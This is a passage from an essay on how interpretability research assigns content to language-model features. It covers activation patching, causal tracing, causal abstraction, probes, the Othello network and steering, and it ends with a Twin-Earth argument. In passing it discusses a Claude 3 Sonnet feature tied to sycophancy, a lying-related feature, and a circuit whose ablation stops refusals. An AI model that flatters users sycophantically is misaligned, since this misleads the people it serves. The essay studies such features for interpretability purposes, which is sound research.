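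In steering, researchers replace a state $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Anthropic's bridge demonstration used one strength throughout, but researchers can try several and see how the effect grows. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses multipliers from 1 to 8 to inject features and from 0 to −8 to suppress them, where 0 is the same as ablation.

### Scoring a patch

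A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gap between two tokens' logits shows how strongly the model prefers one to the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring patches by this gap, which they call the logit difference. The measurement takes three runs:

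- In the clean run, the model receives a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and researchers save its activations.
- In the corrupted run, researchers spoil the important part of the prompt, either by swapping in another landmark or by adding random noise to the numbers that stand for the tower's name.
- In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but researchers overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

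The score is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4.0 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the clean run. With noise on the tower's name, the difference falls to 0.5, and with one component restored it rises to 3.3. The score is then

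$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.8$$

so this one component restores 80 percent of the model's preference for "Paris". The percentage depends on the scale. A logit difference of 4.0 makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome", and a difference of 3.3 makes it about 27 times as probable, so by that measure the patch restores only about half of the preference.

The score is usually between 0 and 1, but *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that it can fall outside this range. A negative score means that the patch moved the model further from the clean answer than the corruption had.

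Researchers can also patch from a corrupted run into a clean one, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress is a different test. If a clean activation restores the answer in a corrupted run, it is sufficient for the answer, given everything else in that run. If a corrupted activation destroys the answer in a clean run, the original activation was necessary. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only when components A and B are both working. Restoring A alone does not bring back the answer, but breaking A alone is enough to lose it. If either component would do, restoring A is enough, and breaking A has no effect because B still produces the answer.

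Language models do contain backups like this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe cases in which ablating one component causes another to compensate for about 70 percent of the loss. Ablation can therefore make an important component look minor. But by using both kinds of patch, researchers can often work out how components depend on each other, which they could not do by reading the texts that activate those components.

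### Where does a model store the location of the Eiffel Tower?

The best-known patching study is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise as the corruption. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as a way of finding where a model represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The example trace in Meng and colleagues' paper uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their Eiffel Tower example comes from a demonstration in which they edited a model's weights.

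Meng and colleagues studied 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the name of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored the clean state for one token in one layer at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 points, almost half the loss.

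States just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces the answer from them. The strong effect in the middle layers, several words earlier, was a new finding. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, restoring a feed-forward part raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention part raised it by up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward parts recall facts about the subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

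Meng and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of one middle layer to make the model produce a different fact. On the project's website, they describe a version of GPT-J edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also affected its answers to questions worded quite differently, such as how to travel to the tower from Berlin or what to see nearby. In a larger test on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The edits did little damage to facts about similar subjects. For these, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing.

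Tracing points to the middle layers, and edits work there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this apparent agreement holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each one at several layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The two were almost unrelated in most layers and had a slightly negative relationship in layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

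Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a network carries information during a run, but they treat where changing the weights would alter the answer as a separate question. An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute.

Zhang and Nanda raised the more basic problem that the tracing result depends on the noise. They used 145 pairs of prompts whose subjects were similar enough to swap, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but swapping the names produced a barely visible one. Across the settings they tried, the peak from noise was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never enters on real text, but they don't call the original result an illusion.

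Chalmers adds that the stored fact seems tied to its wording. A model that has learned to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues report the same limitation and say that each direction needs its own edit. This is a reason to doubt that researchers have found a belief about the tower rather than a habit of following one phrase with another.

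These criticisms are all about the network's internal organisation: where it carries information, how much one state matters, and how far an edit spreads. Researchers could raise and test them by running more interventions, without having to ask whether the state was about the tower in Paris or an exact duplicate elsewhere.

### The invariance argument

Suppose twin networks have identical weights, but one learned from texts about the bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay and the other from texts about a duplicate bridge. Both have a feature that researchers would label "Golden Gate Bridge". There is a short argument that no intervention could show which bridge either feature represents:

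1. The weights, the input tokens and the intervention determine every number that a network computes. If the network chooses its words at random, the random seed belongs on this list too.
2. In activation patching, the inserted value comes from another run of the same network, so the weights and the other input determine that value.
3. Twin networks have the same weights. If researchers give both the same input strings and the same patch, both will compute the same numbers.
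4. A patching score is arithmetic on those numbers, so both networks get the same score. The same is true of any measure of ablation or steering that uses only the network's output.
5. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the other.
6. "This feature represents the bridge in San Francisco" and "this feature represents the duplicate" predict the same result for every intervention. So no intervention result can by itself favour one broad content over the other.

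Let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the input and $h := v$ the intervention. The output is a function $F(W, x, h := v)$, and the location of a bridge is not an argument of $F$. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two hypotheses about content, then $P(E \mid H_1) = P(E \mid H_2)$ for any intervention result $E$.

The first step is hard to deny. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which researchers can observe and change anything. Two computers may round numbers slightly differently, but the rounding is unrelated to bridges. A model that can search the web might receive different pages in different surroundings, but its input strings would then differ as well, so step 3 would not apply.

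The argument is neutral between individualism and anti-individualism, because it leaves open whether the twins' features differ in content. Interventions could not detect such a difference even if it existed, so individualists and anti-individualists should expect the same patching results, and neither can cite those results against the other. Chalmers draws the related conclusion that if content depends on the environment, interpreters will need to know about a system's environment as well as its computational states.

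Interventions can still rule out many labels. Suppose researchers amplify the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and the model starts to write about bridges in Brooklyn, Lisbon and Sydney as often as the one in San Francisco. They would have good reason to change the label to "bridges". If the model wrote only about tolls, "tolls" would better describe the feature's effect. Researchers can test these labels against the output because they predict different strings. The invariance argument applies only to labels that predict the same strings but differ in which object those strings are about.

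### Do experiments smuggle in the environment?

Researchers use their knowledge of the world to choose the inputs for patching experiments and to mark the answers. They choose the Colosseum and the Louvre because they know that these are landmarks in different cities. Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with the capitals of France and Germany. Meng and colleagues took their facts from a knowledge graph, a database of subjects, relations and objects (for example, Megan Rapinoe, the sport she plays professionally, and soccer). Hase and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right. One might therefore object that the results must be about the world too.

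This is true of the choice of prompts, but the written prompts are a list of strings. Researchers could send the list to a laboratory near the duplicate bridge, which would get the same scores. If all the texts in the duplicate's world contain the same strings as ours, researchers there would look for similar contrasts and would probably write the same prompts on their own.

The logit difference requires two answer tokens, but neither has to be the true answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model completes with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which it completes with "America". Merkel had already left office when they published the example in 2024, and Biden left in January 2025. Both completed sentences are now false, but a model with the same weights gives "Germany" and "America" the same logits as before, so each patch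 gets the same score.

Other measures do depend on whether the model's answers are true. Suppose that after training, engineers in one twin's world move the Eiffel Tower to Lyon. Both twins still answer "Paris", but a researcher who checks answers against the facts would mark one twin right and the other wrong. The environment changes the score even though the weights, inputs and patch are the same, so step 4 does not cover this kind of measure.

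However, the difference in marks is not evidence about which tower the network represents. To mark "Paris" wrong, the researcher must assume that the model's words are about the tower the engineers moved. Someone who thought the words were about a different tower, one still standing in Paris, would mark the same answer right. The researcher has therefore assigned a broad content to the words before computing the score, and cannot use the score to confirm it.

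The objection narrows the invariance argument but does not defeat it. The argument covers only what an intervention contributes to a study, and a study usually includes other evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful patch identifies activations that deal with the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. The researchers already know that these prompts name different landmarks, so they can reasonably conclude from the patch that the patched state carries information about a landmark. If they also know which landmark the training texts described, they may even have good grounds for a broad label. But that knowledge comes from studying the texts and their authors, and the patch would have given the same score whatever they had found.

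An anti-individualist could reply that researchers want to explain why the model gets facts about the world right, and that this success involves the environment. That may be right, but it is a claim about what an explanation is for, and more patching experiments cannot settle it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The interventions above test one component at a time. A more ambitious method tests whether a set of internal states works like the steps of a simple algorithm. If so, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers might hope to infer what each state represents from the step it matches.

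Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S_1 = x + y$ and then adds $z$. To test it, researchers pick a place in the network that might hold $S_1$ and record its state when the input is (4, 5, 6). They then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state at that place with the recorded one. If the recorded state holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should add 4 + 5 to 3 and answer 12 instead of 6.

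This swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an exact prediction of the network's answer, taken from the algorithm. Researchers usually measure success by the share of swaps after which the two answers match. If they match for every pair of inputs and every step, the algorithm's steps and the network's states respond to interventions in the same way.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in ways that a logician could work through step by step. A network based on BERT got 88 percent of a difficult test right, while an older kind of network got 46 percent. In the BERT-based network, the researchers found internal states that partly matched these logical steps, but they found none in the older one.

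This is strong evidence about structure, and Geiger and colleagues go further. They say that a state encodes the value of the variable it matches and that purely causal tests establish this content. In the example, the content would be the sum $x + y$. But the test doesn't determine what is being counted. Suppose one network adds up the cars that passed through three toll booths, and an identical network adds up the goals in three football matches. The same swap produces 12 in both. Researchers could rename $S_1$ "cars at the first two booths" or "goals in the first two matches" without changing the algorithm's predictions.

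The definition itself has this limit. The version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own inputs as the algorithm's input variables and the network's top answer as its output. For a language model, the test therefore compares only tokens, and whatever connects those tokens to cars, goals or bridges is outside the comparison. An individualist who says that the sum is the state's narrow content and an anti-individualist who adds that the state also represents cars could both accept every result of the test.

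### How many explanations fit the same results?

Even the structure may be less certain than a perfect match suggests. Recoding a layer's activations before a swap can be reasonable, since information may be spread over many neurons. But Sutter and colleagues showed that if researchers allow recodings of any complexity, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They got a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and untrained language models with random weights.

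The likely reason is that a sufficiently complex recoding can perform computations that the network does not. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only linear recodings, but they then have to assume that the network stores its information linearly. Heap and colleagues found something similar for labels, which scored well on random networks because the scores depended so little on the network. In both cases, a high score means less if an untrained network could also get it.

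Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of problem without any complicated recoding. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every part. They found 85 circuits, or subnetworks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

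When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, where circuits made of different parts were often interchangeable because they did the same job.

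Simplicity does not always help to choose between competing circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A explains the normal behaviour perfectly, and so does an equally simple circuit with only B. If researchers set the input to 0 and force A to 1, however, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so the network must be using both components.

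More interventions can therefore resolve some of this ambiguity, and they can also reveal differences that don't show in behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were right every time, but interchange interventions showed that the smallest group of units that could carry the answer at least 90 percent of the time had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

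Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state which explanations their experiments cannot tell apart. If ablating a circuit stops a model from refusing harmful requests, researchers can say that the circuit affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that it is the only mechanism for refusal. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

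An intervention can often distinguish between candidate circuits or algorithms, as forcing A to 1 does, but none can distinguish between twin networks, because any intervention would have the same result on both. With enough interventions, researchers might eventually narrow the candidates to a single algorithm, but they would still not know which bridge its variables were about. To find that out, they would have to trace the training texts back to the people who wrote them and the bridge those people had seen.

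## Studies that test a label by both causes and effects

Researchers can interpret a feature by what activates it or by how it affects the output. Chalmers points out that these two approaches match two families of philosophical theories about what gives an internal state its content.

One family of theories holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which roughly means whatever it reliably correlates with. On this view, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such an edge is present. Similarly, if a unit in a network typically fires in response to cats, that suggests it represents cats. The theories differ in which correlations count. Teleological theories use those in the environment where the system evolved or learned, informational theories use those in its present environment, and causal theories use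 whatever normally triggers the state. They could therefore assign different contents to a feature that correlated with one topic during training and correlates with another today.

In the other family of theories, a state's content depends on how it is used, so a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. Some of these theories start from the system's overall behaviour, and others from the inferences that involve the state.

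According to Chalmers, many philosophers doubt that a theory of content based on information or use alone is complete. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle those better but often fit several contents equally well. Many recent theories therefore appeal to both, which is a reason to test a feature's label by both the feature's causes and its effects.

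### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from both families into experiments. The starting point is a system that performs a task, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. Its internal states represent a property of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
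- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. The tests rely on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal state alone.

For the information criterion, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the state $h$:

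$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. Suppose half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

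A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information, but the network might not use it. To test for use, researchers change the network's state so that probes become less certain about the property while the probes' predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. The output should then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Harding discusses a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If researchers erase the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should each have a probability of about 50 percent. If the model instead switched to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were", that would not be evidence that it had been using information about number.

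This is hard to do properly, because nobody knows how the rest of the network reads the state. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network. Ideally, the intervention would work on every plausible probe, but researchers can train only a sample of them.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct information in the model's internal state instead of erasing it. In an invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the internal state until probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

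The third criterion also reveals an assumption behind activation patching. Researchers who insert a state from another run assume that the network represented that run's input correctly, but one of the main reasons to study internal states is to find out where the network gets things wrong.

### Yetman's case against the third criterion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps close versions of the first two criteria but drops misrepresentation. Harding included it because correct representations help explain a system's successes and incorrect ones help explain its failures. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither by itself, because the outcome also depends on how the system uses it. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line up its compass backwards, and a driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well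 by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

The maps show that errors in a representation need not coincide with failures in behaviour. This is a problem for Harding's test, which depends on output improving after a correction. It is less of a problem for the criterion itself, which only requires that error be possible. The highway map meets that requirement because most of it is wrong.

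Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman therefore requires a state to contribute to behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change slightly. A feature that affected the output on one prompt but not on a close paraphrase would not qualify.

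### The board inside the Othello network

A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues comes close to meeting all three of Harding's criteria. They trained a language model on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, which listed moves such as F5, D6, C3 but included no rules or description of the board. When a player in Othello traps an opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs, so a square can change colour several times after it is filled. Anyone who wants to know which moves are legal therefore has to work out the current position.

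Yetman reports that the network, at its best, chose a legal move 99.99 percent of the time. After Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, it still chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary games. Yetman concludes that the network can't just have been looking up memorised sequences.

To see whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each of the 64 squares from its activations as black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes had an error rate of only 1.7 percent, but they explain that this does not show that the network itself represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and used them to work out the position from that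 record.

The researchers therefore changed the activations so that a probe would read, for example, a white disc on a square where the transcript implied a black one. The network's next moves then fit the altered board. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, notes that some of the altered positions could not arise in ordinary play, so the network could not have encountered them in training. The experiment also shows how the network could be wrong about the board, since after the change its internal state contradicts the transcript about that square and its moves follow the internal state. This is Harding's misrepresentation test in reverse, because the researchers introduced an error instead of correcting one.

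Later discussion has mostly been about how much the result shows. Wu accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but denies that this shows it could learn the rules of another game from examples. Wu imagines two systems with the same map and the same method of finding routes. Only one can draw a new map from reports about an unfamiliar place, and no one could tell which by asking about the old map. Wu also discusses a 2025 paper by Gupta and Pruthi, who question whether a model of a game's positions and moves amounts to understanding the game.

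The method is also hard to extend beyond games because, as Chalmers points out, training a probe requires knowing the right answers. For Othello, a short program can supply them by computing the correct board from any transcript, but no program can compute everything a web page is about.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues had no such record of correct answers when they studied Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They tried to show that when the feature they named after the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the bridge is reliably present in the text, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

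For the first claim, Anthropic had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 activating examples from across the feature's range. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones occurred on references to nearby tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. One of the strongest examples comes from a text about a different bridge, which the writer compares to the Golden Gate Bridge because of its colour. The feature also responded to photographs, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Anthropic reports that it was active on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well, so no single string could account for all its activations.

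To test the second claim, the researchers amplified the feature. The model's answers began to focus on the bridge even when the question was about something else, as in the example of the $10 and the toll. So the label fitted both the feature's causes and its effects.

Another feature from the same study shows why it helps to test both causes and effects. The researchers amplified it to five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The model's advice changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The researchers called the feature "transit infrastructure" because it was also active on texts about trains, ferries and tunnels. The changed advice alone would have suggested the label "bridges".

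The evidence about the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a gap at low activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The label is accurate for the strongest activations, but these are a small part of the feature's activity. Amplification doesn't fill the gap, because it can push a feature far above its normal range. Wu warns that such results do not by themselves establish a general ability to recognise the bridge. The evidence about both causes and effects therefore comes from the top of the range or beyond it, and is little evidence of what the feature does when it is weakly active on a text about some other monument.

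### Repeating the study on an open model

Outside researchers could not examine Claude's activations. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried the same approach on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic result with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature activated on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when the feature was amplified.

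Other labels were less reliable. The model normally named baseball as its favourite sport. When the researchers amplified a tennis feature slightly, the model named soccer, and it named tennis only when they doubled the strength. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects.

One of the three features was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's causes and effects fit each other, and together they show that the label is wrong and should have described a string of letters.

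### Labels drawn from effects

If activating examples can mislead, researchers might do better to label a feature by what it does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to do this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In the first, they amplify the feature while running the model on 32 random passages and record which tokens' logits change most. A language model then writes a label based on those tokens. The second method predicts the feature's effect instead of measuring it. The researchers apply the model's final step, which turns internal states into logits, directly to the feature's direction and record which tokens score highest and lowest. This takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model.

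They compared these labels with the usual kind on two tests. In the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, each written by the model being studied with a different feature amplified, and picks the set that matches the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

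On one group of autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2 model, the usual labels, which are based on activating examples, passed the output test 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent for labels based on the measured effect and 56.5 percent for labels based on the predicted effect. The usual labels generally did better on the input test. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, they passed it 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 71.2 percent for the two kinds based on effects. Labels that combined all the evidence were generally the best on both tests.

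Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 features, one based on activating examples and the other on the predicted effect. They used only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41 percent of cases. In 23 percent, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other, and in another 23 percent, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. In the remaining 13 percent, the labels had no clear relation. One feature was labelled "notable locations, organizations, or events" from its activating examples, but its predicted effect was to promote words about self-reflection and purpose.

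One feature in the paper has two different labels that make sense together. It was active mainly on texts about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Both labels are accurate, but what the feature represents depends on the theory of representation. Business competition would fit better with a theory based on information, and war with one based on use. It may be best to describe the feature as a rule that connects the two.

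Labels based on effects can sometimes predict causes. Some autoencoder features are "dead", meaning that no text in the researchers' dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the effects of 1,850 dead features to write new inputs for them. These inputs activated 62 percent of the features from the main stream of activations that runs between layers, but only 9.1 percent of those from the feed-forward parts. However, most of the successful inputs were a single token after the marker that opens a text, and only 12 percent were sentences that a language model had written to fit the label. So the effects were a fairly good guide to which words activate a feature, but a poor guide to which topics do.

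### Features whose causes and effects differ

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature's causes and effects match. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would most promote. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more probable a token from the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

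One study gave input and output scores to 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma-2, and few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the output. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both.

An early feature active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A later feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, although the words that most activated it were not on its list of hair words.

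One likely reason a feature's causes and effects can differ is that a language model has to predict the next token. By the later layers, the state at the word "curly" may have more to do with "hair" than with "curly". We should therefore expect this difference in many features, and labelling those features by their causes will give the wrong idea of what they do.

Arad and colleagues found that about 60 percent of features had an output score below 0.01. After they dropped these features, each steered text contained on average about one word from the feature's list, up from 0.5 or 0.6. On a public benchmark, choosing features by their output score made steering with autoencoders two to three times as effective as in earlier results.

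Studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that the features whose activity best correlates with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. *Steering LLMs?* found that features had a surprisingly strong effect on the model's predictions once researchers changed how they chose the labels. With the new labels, steering worked as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The labels may therefore have caused some of the poor results in earlier steering experiments.

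However, a feature may not have a single effect that a label could name. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts, and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. A feature with such inconsistent effects would be a poor candidate for a representation by Yetman's standard, which requires reliable behaviour. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) points out that even reliable steering does not establish that the feature carries out the high-level computation behind the behaviour. The hair feature, for instance, might only make one word more likely.

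A difference between a feature's causes and its effects does not necessarily count against its label. Smoke sets off a smoke alarm, and the alarm makes people leave the building, which is a sensible response to smoke. The Othello network's moves are likewise a sensible response to the position on the board. Researchers should look for a single hypothesis about a feature's content that explains why a feature with these causes should have these effects.

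### A trait of the model or a representation of it

Even when a feature's causes and effects fit together well, there may be another explanation. Researchers associated one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet with sycophancy, or excessive flattery. Chalmers observes that this feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, and that one can be sycophantic without having the concept. The feature seems more like a character trait than a concept. Chalmers allows that the model may have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, which would involve the concept, but says the results do not make this clear.

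A feature like this could easily pass tests of both kinds without representing flattery. Its activity goes together with flattery, and amplifying it would produce more flattery. Similarly, adrenaline in the blood is a good sign that someone's heart is beating fast, and injecting more of it makes the heart beat faster, but adrenaline doesn't represent a heartbeat.

Harding's misrepresentation criterion helps to explain the difference. A feature whose activity makes the model flatter people can hardly misrepresent whether the model is flattering them, whereas the altered Othello state did misrepresent a disc. This is a reason to keep some version of the criterion for features named after the model's own behaviour. Yetman could reply that the other conditions already exclude adrenaline, since the body doesn't use it as a stand-in for information about the heart.

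Researchers could also check whether the feature is active when the model reads about someone else's flattery, such as a courtier's in a novel, or reads a dictionary entry for "sycophant". If it were, that would be further evidence that the feature represents the concept of flattery. Templeton and colleagues similarly found a computer security feature that responded both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws. They also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ, so a feature connected with lying does not show that a model lies.

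### Why agreement does not make content broad

When one hypothesis explains both a feature's causes and its effects, researchers have good evidence that the network uses the information the feature carries. Neither activating examples nor steering can establish this alone.

Combining evidence about a feature's causes and effects does not establish that the network represents the actual bridge. The web pages that activate the feature and the effects that researchers measure are all texts, and twin networks would match on both. The invariance argument therefore applies to the combined evidence as well as to each part.

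A probe can't establish that a feature's content is broad, even though the information criterion involves a correlation with something outside the network, such as a bridge. If the training texts had been about a duplicate bridge, the feature would have carried information about the duplicate. But researchers in the duplicate's world would mark the same strings in the same way and get the same loss. A theory that grounds content in such correlations may well imply that content is broad, and only that theory, together with facts about who wrote the texts, distinguishes the two bridges.

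Harding mentions a distinction, which the philosopher Ned Block discussed, between roles that stay within a system and "long-armed" roles that extend into its surroundings. On the narrower view, the use of the bridge feature ends when the model produces the word "toll", and steering experiments measure only this part. The long-armed view also includes the user reading the answer and driving to a toll plaza in San Francisco.

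Like the results for the network that might have been adding up cars or goals, the Othello results fit more than one label. If the transcripts had recorded a game played with coins on a tray, with heads for black and tails for white, the lists of moves, the trained network and every test result would be the same. The experiments establish a structure of 64 places, each in one of three states, but not what fills the places.

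Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world. Harding avoids the issue by specifying the task in advance, and notes that all the properties in the examples could be properties of language. Harding also reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model can represent things beyond language only if its task involves the world. They also argue that some later training gives models such tasks. If they are right, researchers who want to know whether a feature represents the actual bridge should study what developers rewarded the model for, as well as what activates the feature and what amplifying it does.

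## Thought experiments with identical networks in different surroundings

Researchers can imagine a history in which a model's training texts were about a different bridge but its weights were the same. As with Twin Earth, the question is whether the content of the model's features would also be different. They rely on a thought experiment because they cannot rerun history.

### Twin networks

Suppose engineers on Earth train a language model on everything written in English by 1750. On Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, other engineers do the same with the texts there, and the two corpora match string for string. The cutoff is 1750 because modern chemistry textbooks on the two planets would give different formulas for the liquid. The engineers also start from the same random weights, present the texts in the same order and use computers that round numbers in the same way,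 so training produces identical weights. Both networks have a feature that is active on texts about lakes, rain and thirst, and researchers on both planets label it "water".

Unlike Putnam's two Oscars, networks can have exact duplicates in real life, because their weights are a list of numbers. Anyone who downloads a public model has such a duplicate. The thought experiment only has to imagine the matching corpora.

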